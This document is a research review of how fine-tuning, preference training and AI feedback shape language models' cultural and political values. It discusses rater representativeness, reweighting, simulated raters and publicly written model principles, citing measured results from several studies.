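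The choice of example answers had a large and rapid effect. After training on WildChat, a dataset of real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the smallest Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral on immigration, and most of that change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic tasks and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged but made support 15 points more likely. These shifts matched the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and models wrote the answers in both. The tuned models' stances therefore came largely from older models, without new human raters.

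Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on two popular preference datasets, Anthropic's human comparisons and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. They compared DPO, the related method SimPO, and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model. The table shows how much training on UltraFeedback changed the probability of a supportive answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
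|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Most of the changes in the table are minimal, as the paper says, but the 27-point rise on climate change is not small next to the 38 points from fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally weak effect to the data. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style, so raters who disagreed about immigration would have had few chances to show it.

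To test this explanation, the team built a dataset of clearly contrasting answers. For each of 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version, the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other, the labels were reversed. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on the first version shifted it toward support by 0.53 with DPO, 0.15 with SimPO and zero with PPO. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, a stance it had rarely taken after fine-tuning.

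All three methods used the same preferences, so differences in the ratings cannot explain PPO's weak effect. The likely cause is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, since weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. Two companies with identical ratings could therefore end up with models that reflect their raters' values to very different degrees. The preferences used in training were unanimous, whereas real raters disagree.

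Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the level of disagreement. They chose US survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then built 11 datasets in which the first group's answers made up anything from 0 to 100% of the examples, and trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning, alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both. To score a model, they counted the answers that matched either group's majority:

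agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2).

If training reproduced the mixture of answers in the data, a dataset with 70% of its answers from group 1 would give a score of 0.7. On questions covered in training, all five training sequences exaggerated the imbalance in the data. Models that reasoned before answering stayed much closer to the mixture. On new questions, the models still shifted toward the larger group, but less, and the effect leveled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the data.

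Liu and colleagues also tried to correct models that already favored one party. A second round of fine-tuning on evenly mixed answers brought them back to about 0.5, but DPO on evenly mixed data left them close to where they had been. DPO made a strongly partisan model even-handed only when the data contained a clear majority of the other party's answers. By analogy, a model may keep the lean it got from its example answers even if the developer recruits a perfectly representative rater pool.

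The training data in this experiment were mainly opinion questions, whereas InstructGPT's raters saw far fewer prompts about values. Models still exaggerated the imbalance when the team added general tasks. Because the groups were American, the study is better evidence of how training treats majorities than of how countries differ.

Other work also suggests that much of a model's behavior settles during fine-tuning. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers in 96 categories and measured how often they gave the most common answer among 105 models. The open model OLMo 3.1 32B gave that answer 23% of the time before supervised fine-tuning and 54% after it. Part of the rise reflects learning to answer questions at all. Fine-tuning also partly strengthened tendencies that came from pretraining text, since the base models tested already ranked the most common answer first among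 the leading candidates in 56 to 68% of categories.

In 2026, a Google DeepMind team found a similar pattern in much larger systems. After only supervised fine-tuning, the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash performed very similarly to the finished models on a range of safety tests. The tests did not cover cultural values, and the team cautioned against assuming that other companies' models behave the same way.

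The most direct evidence about WEIRD countries comes from *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026). Ziaei asked models to predict how real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries answered six questions, given a short description of each person. She then divided the spread of the predicted answers by the spread of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the model reproduced the right amount of disagreement within a country, and a ratio near 0 means it gave nearly everyone there the same answer.

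| Stage | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The later rows are successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama. The gap between WEIRD and other countries opened during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began, and hardly changed afterward. GPT-4o and a Tülu model that Ziaei had further trained on survey answers predicted that every respondent would answer "never" when asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

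The base model's ratios do not prove that it understood the countries equally well. It predicted 50.3% of answers correctly, while always guessing the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%, so much of its wide spread may have been random error. Qwen models also showed little or no gap, so fine-tuning does not always create one. Because the models were imitating particular people, the results measure how well they represent others' opinions, not which values they express by default.

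### Models before and after tuning

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) also compared the default opinions of base models with those of tuned ones, using 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. It compared the probabilities that nine models gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups, defined by characteristics such as income, religion and politics. The similarity score accounts for how far apart two answers are, so "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". A score of 1 means that a model's distribution of answers matches a group's exactly.

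The table shows a base model and a tuned model from each of two companies, OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs.

| Group | OpenAI base | OpenAI tuned | AI21 base | AI21 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
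| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

The OpenAI models are davinci, the base model, and text-davinci-003, the tuned one. Of the groups in the table, davinci was closest to people on low incomes, and text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals. Across the whole study, OpenAI's tuned models were closest to Americans who were liberal, well educated and well paid. But text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals. It moved less far from liberals and high earners than from conservatives and low earners.

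The main reason is that text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, such as approval of President Biden, whereas even liberals disagree with one another. The model's similarity to a group falls less when most of the group shares its most probable answer than when most of the group rejects it. Base models may be close to low-income Americans only because, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, they spread probability almost evenly across the answers, which makes them look similar to whichever groups are most divided.

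Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest in opinion to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the InstructGPT labelers, who were mostly young and college-educated. They warned against concluding that the labelers caused the match, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated the data for its commercial models. The polls also covered only Americans, so they cannot show whether the models resembled people in the Philippines or Bangladesh, where many of the labelers came from. AI21's tuned model still behaved much like a base model, so tuning does not always produce a liberal lean.

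Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) extended the comparison to other countries in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They chose 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that had answers from all seven of the countries they studied: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. For each model, they calculated how much closer its answers were to Americans' answers than to those from each other country. In Llama 2, tuning raised this gap from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but the tuned model was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The gaps for Germany, Australia and Brazil changed little.

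The other chat models in the study, all small, showed similar trends. Their shifts of a few points could partly reflect more decided answers, as with text-davinci-003. But the models shifted similarly even though their ratings came from different sources. Only Meta's Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. The other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, learned from GPT-4's preference labels, so human raters cannot have directly caused their shift. Raters could have influenced it indirectly through GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, or through the human-written examples in some of the fine-tuning data.

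Ryan and colleagues separated the stages more clearly in a test of skill. Models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and tried to guess the secret word. The base models did about equally badly on all three dialects. In one model built on Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference training changed the results much less. The test measured a skill, not a value, but its results show that a gap between users can open before any preference training.

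The same paper includes an unusually direct look at whether a reward model's leanings reach the chat model. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. They ranked the countries by average position. For about 20 countries that Gallup had asked Americans to rate, the rank correlation with American opinion was 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 one. Britain, Canada and Japan ranked near the top and North Korea at the bottom.

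These preferences looked American, but the study did not compare them with polls from other countries. People in many places might rank Canada above North Korea. Morocco was also among the highest-ranked when Ryan and colleagues considered all 181 countries, which doesn't seem like a typical American choice.

Starling's chat model was trained with this reward model but did not learn its ranking. Ryan and colleagues estimated the chat model's ranking from how well it predicted each answer. This ranking agreed closely with those of other models built on Mistral but poorly with the reward model's. They suggest that the prompts used in preference training did not include questions like these, so the rewards never influenced the answers. The two rankings came from different measures, which could account for some of the mismatch. Still, the result suggests that a chat model's values can't be reliably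 inferred from its reward model, or from the people whose preferences the reward model predicts.

Tuning also moves different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models put a person's own preferences ahead of cultural norms. After instruction tuning, Llama models favored personal preferences considerably more and Qwen models a little more, but DeepSeek and Mistral models became more likely to follow the norm. If tuning always passed on the individualism of WEIRD raters, all four should have moved toward personal preference.

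### When a model does the rating

GPT-4's labels for Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr are examples of AI feedback. Developers can get such labels faster and more cheaply than human ones, and can guide the labeling with written principles. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a version of this approach called Constitutional AI. A language model reads two candidate answers and a principle, such as a request for the less harmful answer, and picks the answer that better fits the principle. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, much as they would on human choices.

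The principles serve as a rater's instructions, and the people who write them have a similar influence. But "less harmful" is as open to interpretation here as in guidelines for human raters, and the labeling model interprets it using what it learned in its own training. If a single model labels a whole dataset, it is in effect a rater pool with one member. More labels from that model can reduce random errors but cannot balance its outlook against others.

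Several studies have examined the outlook of model judges that receive no further guidance from developers. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) had reward models choose between answers to questions from the World Values Survey. With no information about the user, the models systematically favored secular and self-expressive answers. Their preferences were more consistent on style than on values, and all of them favored long, formal answers. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), model judges tended to agree most with white, college-educated annotators. Telling the judges which group to represent moved them closer to some groups but further from others, especially minorities. A developer who replaces WEIRD raters with a model may therefore end up with much the same preferences.

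How well a model can stand in for local raters varies greatly, even within one region. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) asked people from five African communities to rate how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture, and compared their ratings with those of model judges. GPT-5.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the Luo, 0.70 with the Hausa and 0.51 with both the Kikuyu and the Xichangana group, but only 0.28 with the AmaXhosa. The AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as the Luo raters did, so disagreement among them does not explain the low figure. A developer who checked the judge only against Luo raters would not have seen how poorly it matched the AmaXhosa.

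The labeling model's origins also affect its ratings. Christian and colleagues showed that reward models keep some of the leanings of the language models they start from. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that they slightly favor answers written by their own base model, regardless of their preference data. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that scores were inconsistent across languages. One reward model built on Qwen was most consistent when prompted in Chinese, while two built on Llama and Gemma favored English. The paper suggests that the mix of languages in the training text may be the cause. But it assumes that Qwen learned mostly from Chinese, whereas Takase and Honda estimated that Qwen 3's text was nearly three-quarters English.

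More specific principles can override these defaults, at least in part. Community Alignment reports that GPT-4o, when told which value to look for, chose the right answer in 86% of test comparisons on the traditional-secular axis and 78% on the other axis. A developer could therefore use a model with secular leanings to produce labels that favor traditional answers, provided the model can still identify which answers fit a principle it does not follow.

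Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that training can damage this ability. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one end. The models soon chose that end by default, even on topics left out of the training, such as work and family. With more training, the models also stopped choosing the other end when told to.

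In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which option expressed the other value. A labeling model has essentially the same task, since it must pick the option that fits a stated value. Llama 3.1's success at recognizing both values fell to nearly zero. A little extra training on recognition raised it above 90%, while the model mostly kept its new default. The original training was deliberately one-sided, and commercial models learn from far more varied data, so their losses are probably smaller. But the experiment shows that a labeling model may fail to apply a principle about respecting other cultures even when it is given one.

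A model's values can also spread through data unrelated to values. Liu and colleagues took versions of Llama that leaned toward opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller models on these answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models differed in the same direction as the models that produced the answers, including on opinion questions that those original models had never trained on. The experiment used example answers rather than preference labels, but it still means that a developer can't keep another model's values out of a dataset just by removing questions about politics or religion.

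According to *What Broke & Why*, developers building models for reasoning or for work as agents often skip preference training, whether it uses human raters or AI feedback. They instead use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether code runs correctly. These checks contain no opinions about family or religion, but they do not remove the leanings a model already has. In Ziaei's tests of Tülu 3, this kind of training left the gap between WEIRD and other countries almost unchanged.

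## Changing the sample of raters or reweighting it

The most direct way to measure the raters' influence is to change only the raters. Researchers would show the same candidate responses, with the same instructions, to people in two countries, train one copy of a model on each country's choices, and compare the copies. It isn't clear whether anyone has published such an experiment. Existing studies either compare groups within Western countries or change the questions and the language along with the raters.

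### Same set of answers, different raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a shared set of 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. Using DPO, they trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from white and Black participants. They repeated this with seven starting models.

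GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on ratings from liberals or white participants scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives or Black participants. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points and raised emotional awareness by 8. The difference between rater groups was therefore about a seventh as large as the whole effect of training for toxicity, and more than half as large for emotional awareness.

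How the team combined the ratings also mattered. Toxicity fell by 24 points when they kept every rating, but by only 16 when they replaced each answer's ratings with the majority verdict. That 8-point difference is larger than the one between women's and men's ratings.

The scores for emotional awareness are hard to interpret. Conservative and Black participants had rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants had, so the groups may have meant different things by the term, and GPT-4o-mini's scoring may be closer to white liberals' use of it. The results could also be due to chance, because each person rated only five answers and the groups being compared did not rate exactly the same ones. All seven models learned from the same ratings, so their agreement does not rule out a fluke in who took part. Ali and colleagues also did not train separate models on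 American and German ratings, and both countries are WEIRD.

### Native speakers rating answers about their own cultures

*CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) did use raters from outside the West, but only nine: two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers. They scored answers from nine language models from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The 3,490 questions were mostly about the raters' own cultures and in their own languages. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each question, trained four small models on the pairs with DPO, and tested them on 150 other questions per culture. GPT-4o graded their answers against reference answers.

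All 12 combinations of model and culture improved, by between 0.01 points (Mistral on Japanese culture) and 1.10 points (Llama on Chinese culture). But the questions and languages were new as well as the raters, so the change of raters may not account for all of the improvement. Two of the team's other experiments help to separate these influences. One used the same questions with MAPO, a method that takes its preferences from the model itself. The other used a translated part of UltraFeedback, the general-purpose dataset that GPT-4 labeled.

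| Model and culture | Before | Native raters | MAPO | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Chinese | 6.49 | 6.90 | 6.34 | 6.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Arab | 5.33 | 5.85 | 5.76 | 5.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 3.78 | 4.89 | 4.75 | 4.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arab | 3.30 | 3.87 | 4.11 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Chinese | 7.29 | 7.61 | 7.64 | 7.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arab | 4.62 | 5.06 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Mistral 7B, Chinese | 3.53 | 3.61 | 3.58 | 3.31 |
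| Mistral 7B, Arab | 2.11 | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.22 |

Averaged over these rows, the native ratings raised scores by 0.46 points, MAPO by 0.36 and UltraFeedback by 0.21. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without native raters, although they helped, especially with Gemma on Chinese culture. The comparison is rough, because MAPO differs from DPO in more than the source of the preferences. The training method can also matter as much as the data. Gemma scored 6.39 on Arab culture when trained on the same native ratings with a different method, KTO.

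Further training on Japanese text raised scores much more than adding ratings from Japanese raters did. Guo and colleagues tested Swallow, a set of models that other developers made by training Llama, Gemma and Mistral further on Japanese text and example answers. The original Llama scored 2.63 on Japanese culture and the Swallow version scored 5.69. Adding the native ratings raised that to 6.01. For Gemma, the Swallow training added 1.42 points and the ratings added another 0.10.

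These scores mainly reflect knowledge of a culture. The team left out contested subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified, and kept to questions on which people within a culture largely agree. CARE shows that native raters can help a model describe Chinese customs. It does not show whether they would make the model's advice less secular or individualist.

### Local prompts and survey answers

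*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) used prompts written by native speakers and preferences generated by GPT-4. Speakers of eight languages wrote around 900 requests per language that were likely to provoke harmful answers, and marked each harm as "global" or "local". One Filipino example of a local harm was a question about why the Badjao, an indigenous group, should not be educated. The team had a language model write variations on 100 prompts per language, generated two answers to each, and had GPT-4 choose between them. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six of the languages.

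Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers cut the share of harmful responses by 57% on a common set of translated prompts. Adding DPO left the reduction at 55%, so the comparisons did not further improve safety, although they did improve general answers. On the native speakers' own prompts, the reduction was 79% in Arabic, 72% in Hindi and 32% in French. Training only on local harms reduced both kinds of harm more than training only on global ones did. The study shows that local prompts are useful, but its design leaves the effect of using local raters unknown.

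Native speakers might label preference data very differently from GPT-4. In samples of the model's answers, they judged about twice as many harmful as GPT-4 did, both before training (57% against 31%) and after fine-tuning and DPO (31% against 14%), though both found that the model had improved. Raters who are stricter than GPT-4 may still choose the same answer from a pair, so the effect on preference data is unknown.

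Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used no raters and instead trained models on survey answers. They first asked three models to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10, each time giving the model the country, sex, age group and education of one of 63 groups of people in the United States, Slovakia and China. For each group, they compared 100 model answers with people's answers in the World Values Survey. Their measure can be read as the average number of points the model's answers would have to move to match the distribution of the people's answers.

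For each of two models, they then picked the five groups it represented worst and fine-tuned it on those groups' most common answers to non-religious questions. For the Polish model Bielik, all five groups were American, and the average distance fell from 3.1 points to 2.6. For Alibaba's small Qwen3 4B, all five were Chinese, and the distance rose from 5.2 points to 5.9. Qwen had already described secular Chinese people as quite religious, and training it on their other opinions made it describe them as even more religious.

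Although Bielik improved, its distance from Chinese groups grew by 50% on average, while its distance from Slovak groups shrank by 10%. After training, the five worst-represented groups all consisted of older Chinese people. Training had made the model's answers more religious, which brought them closer to those of Slovaks and Americans but further from those of Chinese people. An average over all the groups left out of training showed no significant harm, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

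Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that raters caused Qwen's original error by preferring answers that sounded respectful of religion. They did not test Qwen's base model or have any information about its raters, so this remains a guess. The results also come from a single test question.

### Giving existing raters different weights

A developer who cannot recruit new raters can change how much each existing rater counts, as survey researchers routinely do with respondents. Each rater gets

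weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample.

When training the reward model, the developer multiplies each comparison's contribution by the rater's weight. Here, a group's share of the sample means its share of the comparisons.

In the job offer example, group 1 made up 80% of the raters but only 20% of the target population. Each member of group 1 gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each member of group 2 gets 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The weighted share of raters who prefer the ambitious advice is then 30%, matching the target population, instead of 60%.

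The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on the smaller group. A common rule of thumb for the loss is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

In a pool of 1,000 raters, 800 have a weight of 0.25 and 200 have a weight of 4. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 800 × 0.0625 + 200 × 16 = 3,250. The effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 3,250, or about 308, so the weighted pool is roughly as informative as 308 raters recruited in the right proportions. Its margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 3 for 1,000 raters recruited that way, but this increase is small compared with the 30-point error that weighting removes.

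Reweighting loses more precision in smaller pools. If eight people from one group and two from another rate the same prompt, and weighting gives the two 80% of the total weight, the effective number of raters is about three. Only one of the 115 general workers who answered Anthropic's early demographic survey was Hispanic, compared with about a fifth of Americans. Weighting by ethnicity would give that person a fifth of the total weight and, if the other 114 counted equally, reduce the effective sample to about 22.

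Reweighting cannot add a group that is missing from the sample. PRISM had no participants living in India or China, so any weighting of its data would still leave out the preferences of more than a third of the world's people. Reweighting also cannot correct for raters who are unlike the rest of their group.

Developers could weight by education as well as country, but dividing raters more finely quickly leaves too few people in each group. Only two of the InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey lacked a degree, too few to represent less educated people in all ten of the labelers' countries. Weighting also doesn't help when the candidate responses are all alike, which is why *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used a model to write deliberately varied ones.

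### Models in place of missing raters

If a pool has no Ghanaian raters, a developer might ask a language model to choose as a Ghanaian would. This costs little, but the model's accuracy depends on what it has learned about Ghanaians. For most countries, telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from that country moved its answers closer to the country's position on the cultural map, but a considerable gap remained on average.

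*LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested simulated raters on rating text, the task they would have to do. It gave 23 open-weight models texts that Americans had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness, and compared the models' probabilities for each rating with the ratings from each group. With instruction-tuned models, describing the rater to the model barely changed the average match, because gains for majority groups offset losses for minorities. The losses were largest for offensiveness and grew when the description combined two traits, such as race and gender. Base models did not show this asymmetry, so instruction tuning may be responsible.

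In one example, a simulated rater understated the disagreement among human raters. A Reddit comment mocked old men who "tell women what they can and can't do with their bodies". When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Of the four women who had rated the comment, two chose that answer, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". Four people are too few to represent women in general.

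Generating more simulated raters does not solve this, because they all share one model's mistakes. Counting a thousand simulated raters as a thousand people when calculating effective sample size would make the data look far more reliable than they are.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* turned individual respondents' answers to the questions behind the cultural map into short descriptions of what each person valued, then had models answer other survey questions as those people. The average prediction across many of these personas was closer to the national average than predictions from prompts that gave only a country or a person's demographic traits. The gains were largest for countries that the models had predicted badly, such as Ghana.

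The simulated populations still disagreed too little. The researchers corrected this by adjusting the probability of each answer:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × answer's position on the scale).

Setting T above 1 spreads the answers out, and β is set so that their average stays the same. This brought the variety of answers much closer to that of real people. Both the personas and the choice of T depend on survey data from real respondents, so the method can extend a good sample to new questions, but someone still has to collect that sample. The method also predicts averages on multiple-choice questions, and may not predict which of two long chatbot answers a particular person would prefer.

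### Asking the public for principles

Developers have also consulted the public about the principles behind a model's behavior. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily by race, and it left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements.

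To avoid simply following the majority, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. One with unanimous support in the first group and 50% in the second scores only 0.5. The statements that met the cutoff became the "constitution", or list of principles, for the labeling model. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more.

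Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness and slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

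On opinion polls, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the standard model to every American political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Americans had asked for an impartial chatbot, and one that avoids political opinions will not answer a poll as they do.

The experiment isolates the effect of the principles well, but it does not test the effect of changing the raters, because both models learned helpfulness from the same human ratings. Everyone who contributed to the public's constitution was American.

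OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) drew on a wider group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. Three of the answers had been written to cover different opinions. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English. OpenAI also had GPT-5 Thinking rank the answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements centered on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

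The company used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of those changes. It did not train a model on the participants' rankings or measure how the new wording changed a model's answers, so the exercise cannot show how much a more international sample matters. The company also focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for later work. The 80% figure is an average over all participants, and agreement could be considerably lower in some countries than in others.

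In a later project, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected explicit criteria from a crowd to explain why people preferred particular answers to contested prompts. Scores based on these criteria predicted held-out rankings. Such criteria could help distinguish raters who want different things from raters who want the same thing but disagree about which answer provides it.

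## Whether a skewed sample shows that a model has the wrong values

Critics of rater pools often conclude both that a model does not represent humanity and that it should have different values. Sampling data can show that the model is unrepresentative, but the conclusion that its values should change also requires a premise about whose values it ought to have, which sampling data cannot provide.

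In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind appeals to the distinction between facts and values. What people do or believe does not settle what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. A model therefore can't become ethical just by learning from human choices, even from a perfect sample of them. Wedgwood and colleagues, who compare models with the World Values Survey, similarly warn that a model does not become more correct when its answers move closer to a country's, and that the survey answers are not a social ideal.

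### One pool, three target populations

The job offer example shows how much the choice of target population matters. Suppose that 70% of Americans, 30% of Indians and 40% of people elsewhere prefer answer A, which advises the user to follow their ambitions. In this version, half the raters are American, and 54% of all raters choose A. The table compares that figure with the share who prefer A in three possible target populations. All the numbers are invented, though the makeup of "all adults" is roughly right.

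| Group | US | India | Elsewhere | Prefer A | Error of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater pool | 50% | 10% | 40% | 54% | |
| The product's users | 45% | 15% | 40% | 52% | +2 points |
| All adults | 5% | 18% | 77% | 40% | +14 points |
| Citizens of India | 0% | 100% | 0% | 30% | +24 points |

The pool matches the product's users almost perfectly and misrepresents the other two populations. For an American school system, it would be 16 points off in the opposite direction. The right comparison depends on what the model is for, which can't be determined from the ratings, and each choice has problems. For example, a company that picks its current users leaves out anyone who tried the product and stopped using it because they disliked its advice.

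Even after researchers choose a population, the result can depend on how they weight its subgroups. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes "user-representative" datasets, which represent every subgroup of users equally, however small. Under that rule, the three groups in the example would count equally and only 47% would prefer A, so the majority would flip even though the target population is still the product's users. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) recommends that researchers specify the population, the purpose of the sample and what they mean by representativeness.

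Some developers name a target. Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view". The result depends on the weights. In the example, it is 40% if every adult counts equally and 52% if every user does. If "humanity" means all adults, showing that the pool is mostly American is enough to show that it misses the company's own target. Altman also said that the base model reflects "the collective of humanity", which is hard to reconcile with how much of the training text is in English.

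The critique can also undermine a justification for a model's values. If a developer defends a model's advice on the grounds that people prefer it, but the only people asked were 40 contractors, the defense fails for everyone else. The advice might still be good, but the developer needs another reason for it. Similarly, if a model condemns wife-beating only because its raters were Western, that explains where the view came from but doesn't give anyone a reason to reject it.

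### Human rights in the answers of less WEIRD models

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether less WEIRD models have a moral drawback. They put World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen, and BLOOM, an open model whose training text covers 46 languages. They sampled many answers to each question from each model, measured how closely the distribution of answers matched each country's, and ranked the countries by their similarity to each model.

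They then ranked the countries on each part of the acronym. The criteria were whether a country counts as Western, its average years of schooling, an index of industrial performance, income per person, and its political rights score from the organization Freedom House. To compare a model's ranking with each of these, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which checks every pair of countries. Without ties,

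correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A value of 1 would mean that the more Western, educated or rich a country was, the more closely the model's answers resembled that country's, without exception. A value of 0 would mean no relation.

To find human rights violations, Zhou and colleagues gave three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) each question and answer, together with a human rights document. They counted a violation if at least two of the models judged that the answer violated an article. They repeated this for the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters, from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab states and Africa.

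| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Correlation with "democratic" | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

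The last four columns give the share of answers that violated each document. The models differed less on education, industry and income, where all the correlations were between 0.11 and 0.26.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights, especially on gender and equality. BLOOM and Llama-3, for instance, agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. The most WEIRD model, GPT-3.5, answered that it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. In the survey, 91% of respondents in New Zealand and 23% in Tajikistan gave that answer. The researchers infer that resembling WEIRD populations is not always a fault, and that representing more cultures brings a risk of discriminatory beliefs.

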